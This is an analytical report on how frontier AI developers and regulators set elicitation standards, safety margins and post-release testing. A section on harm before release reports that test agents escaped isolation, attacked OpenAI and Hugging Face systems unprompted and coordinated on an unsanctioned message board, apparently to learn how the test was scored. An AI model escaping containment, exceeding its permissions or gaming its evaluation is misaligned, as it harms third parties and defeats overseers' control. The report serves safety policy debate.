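OpenAI has the most specific rule on elicitation. Its testers should approximate the most that an adversary could get from the model, using the highest settings, the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the testers should also fine-tune the model, since outsiders will. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge later.

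Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses alert thresholds, which are scores set low enough to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. The company can lower a threshold or test more often if models improve faster than it expected.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | "Significant effort", with no fixed standard | Best scaffolds and settings, no refusals, fine-tuning if the weights will be public | Scaffolds and other additions that users are likely to build |
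| Safety margin | No number | No number, but allows for uncertainty | Alert thresholds below the dangerous level |
| What triggers new work | A significantly more capable model | A new frontier model, a major change in how people can use an old one, or an unexpected jump in ability | Regular tests, more frequent if progress speeds up |
| After release | A Risk Report every three to six months | Watches for new techniques and retests as needed | Updates its safety argument if monitoring calls for it |

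None of the three commits to a margin of a specific size. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's text, objecting that the tests are not meant to establish a lower bound. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account, but an outsider who reads that a model scored 30% against a threshold of 50% cannot tell whether OpenAI would consider that far enough below the threshold.

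In August 2026 OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting its framework, after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 1, after more tests, the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Repeated testing before release worked as intended here, because it confirmed the capability while OpenAI could still add protections.

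### A worked example

Suppose a developer requires strong safeguards for any model that people could get to complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. Its model scores 30%. Under the rule S0 + m < T, the developer may release the model without them only if the margin m is less than 20 points. The table shows the result when the developer sets m to match expected later gains of 5, 15 or 25 points.

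| Later gain | Best later score | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 35% | Release | Release |
| 15 points | 45% | Release, then retest | Release only if 15 points is the most that anyone will ever add |
| 25 points | 55% | Blocked until safeguards are in place | Blocked, because users can remove safeguards |

Gains of this size have happened. METR's tools raised GPT-4's score on METR's tasks by eight points, though that could have been chance. A better scaffold raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC games by 25 points.

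A developer that keeps the weights can manage with a smaller margin because it can test again. Its margin has to cover only the gains that will arrive before the next test:

current score + gain expected before the next test < T.

Suppose the total gain reaches 5 points after six months, 15 after a year and 25 after 18 months. The developer tests every six months and forecasts each step correctly. At release it expects 35% by the next test, so it can go ahead. Six months later it measures 35% and expects 45%, which is still acceptable. After a year it measures 45% and expects 55%, so it must add safeguards then. Users will have had the model for a year without those safeguards, but the model will not have crossed the threshold in that time.

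The developer of an open-weight model can't revisit its decision after release, so it has to compare the final 55% with the threshold on the first day and must keep the weights private.

In practice nobody knows which gain will occur. If the developer thinks the chances of the three gains are 50%, 35% and 15%, the average gain is 11.5 points and the expected score is 41.5%. That looks safe, but there is still a 15% chance that the model will cross the threshold. Suppose that it would cross after one year. A developer that notices and responds within a month faces an expected

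0.15 × 1 = 0.15 months

above the threshold. For an open-weight model, the figure over the first three years is

0.15 × 24 = 3.6 months,

or 24 times as long, and it keeps growing. An average gain can therefore be a reasonable basis for a decision that the developer can reverse, but not for one that it can't.

A margin can also be too large. With a margin of 25 points, the developer would always block the model, although on these odds it would have stayed below the threshold 85% of the time. The laboratory trial with novices suggests that thresholds based on written tests may already be cautious for some risks. Adding a wide margin to a cautious threshold would delay useful models for little benefit.

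The example also assumes that the developer learns of new methods when users do. That may be true of a scaffold that someone posts online, but a criminal group or a government would keep its own methods private.

### European and Californian law

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the *Code of practice for general-purpose AI models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but its safety chapter is more demanding than the companies' own policies in several ways. Testers must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what realistic misusers could achieve. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for uncertainties, including weak elicitation. Neither the Code nor the companies' policies give a number for the margin.

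The Code also requires developers to monitor their models after release and give independent evaluators access to them. Developers must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. For a company's most capable models, they must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. They must also update a model's report if they have reason to think that their case for its safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include new tools, more computing time for each answer, and research that undermines the original tests. A scaffold that greatly increases what an old model can do would therefore require an updated report under the Code, while Anthropic's own rules for extra analyses do not mention that case.

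The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. It can also order a recall, but this would not retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The law sets no standard for how thoroughly developers must elicit a model's capabilities, and it requires no safety margin for capabilities discovered later.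 A better scaffold built by an outsider does not modify the model, so it would not by itself require a new report. But large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which can begin before pre-release tests are done.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's models caused harm during testing. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was running internal hacking evaluations with reduced safeguards to measure the full risk. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it.

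A METR investigation reported in August found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

A rule that requires safeguards only before release would not have prevented this. The case also exposes a conflict within the rules on elicitation. To find a model's upper limit, testers remove its refusals, give it the best tools and let it run for a long time, but each step also makes the test more dangerous if the model escapes. More thorough elicitation therefore needs stronger containment, and a tester that can't provide it may have to accept a less informative score.

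OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It admits that these arguments are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

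The law is less clear about this stage. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission nevertheless planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments.

### Less time and harder measurements

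All of these rules depend on tests that take time. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, Financial Times, 2025) reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model it covers and adds slower expert studies only when its safety advisers ask for them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company now improves its models too often to rely on slow tests alone. Automated tests can keep up with frequent releases, but they are also the most likely to use one scaffold and one budget for everything.

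The abilities are also becoming harder to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model could automate AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for this ability, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

METR came to a similar view in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newest tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. To find out how long people need for a 27-hour task, a tester has to pay a skilled person for more than three working days. At that rate of doubling, the best horizon grows by a factor of

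2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8 to 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

between two of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Most of that growth comes with new models, which Anthropic has to analyse separately if they are significantly more capable. But it also makes old tests too easy, and a test that nearly every model passes cannot show how much a better scaffold would add.

A review that METR published in October 2026 shows how much can depend on such measurements. METR examined the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that argues the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained the models to behave. METR called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods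 would detect a higher risk.

One can write the risk roughly as

chance that the model is able to do it × chance that it tries × chance that nobody stops it.

If the first factor is 2%, the risk is low even when the other two are poorly known. If a better scaffold or a larger budget shows that the first factor is 20%, the risk is ten times as high, and the argument has to rely on the two factors that METR trusted less. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its case, saying that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

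### Controls beyond the model

Goemans and colleagues conclude that testing before release isn't enough on its own. They first propose that testers estimate what an actor with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than look for an absolute upper limit. This makes the margin easier to discuss, because a red team can imitate "a criminal group with $100,000 and three months". Testers then have to repeat the estimate as the same money buys more.

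They would also have developers keep testing after release, much as drug regulators monitor medicines already on sale. Developers would follow public leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new techniques, then retest their released models. This would have worked well for the ARC scaffold, the chess prompts and step-by-step prompting, because people discussed all of them in public. It would have been much less useful against the group that built its own attack software around Claude. Anthropic caught that group by monitoring its own service.

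Forecasting might give earlier warning. Goemans and colleagues think it is most promising for gains from extra computing time, which tend to follow regular curves, as in AISI's hacking results. Gains from scaffolds are harder to predict, and gains from secret data are harder still. Goemans and colleagues accept that developers can't yet base a safety decision on such forecasts.

Other proposals would put duties on people who did not train the model. A company that builds a coding agent far more capable than the model inside it would have to test that agent. This puts the duty on whoever knows most about the system, but regulators would need to pick out the few systems that matter from a very large number. Cloud providers could check who their customers are, scan some of their work for signs of misuse, or look for unusual surges in computing use.

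Privacy is the main objection to monitoring by cloud companies. Contracts and privacy law limit what a provider may inspect, and customers who rent hardware to run a model themselves may expect their work to stay confidential. Goemans and colleagues suggest examining records only when several warning signs coincide. They also doubt that computing use alone would reveal misuse. AISI paid about $10 for a long hacking attempt, and a charge that small would not stand out among ordinary customers' bills.

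Cost is another objection. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, and smaller companies would find this harder to afford. Goemans and colleagues warn that licensing could favour established firms and that internal safety procedures could become box-ticking.

Critics can also reply that the base model still sets most of the limits. Many of the best-known gains from scaffolds, including Google's Big Sleep, came from models at or near the frontier, so the decision to train and release a model remains the most effective point of control. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime's tools, which supports this view. That is a reason to keep testing the model, as Goemans and colleagues also want, but it doesn't tell a developer how large a margin to leave for a strong model.

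In case these measures fail, Goemans and colleagues also want society to make harmful plans harder to carry out, for example by having companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders. This defence works whether the dangerous ability came from the original model or from a scaffold built two years later. They also warn that tests would be even weaker for models that keep learning after release, because their weights would change after testing.

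### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would place independent evaluators inside AI companies. The law's other four elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. Anthropic has already given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that will work on its premises.

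Access of this kind could fix some of the failures in earlier tests. Someone inside the company can see what its staff achieve with a model before its release, and whether the official tests left out a method the staff use every day, although six people cannot try everything that millions of users will.

Secrecy limits what the public can learn. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other companies speed up too. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about how fast the models are improving.

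Outside reviews can also arrive late. Anthropic's current policy asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before its board considers the report, but it does not yet require this. It must arrange a full review only if the trust that oversees the company asks for one, or if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Requiring a review before every release could allow reviewers to influence the decision, but it might delay each release by a month.

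Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is leading the race it wants to slow down. The objection also applies to evaluators who work there by invitation, on terms that the company wrote and could change. Anthropic partly agrees, writing in its policy that third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough. In Europe, the Commission now has the legal power to make that decision.
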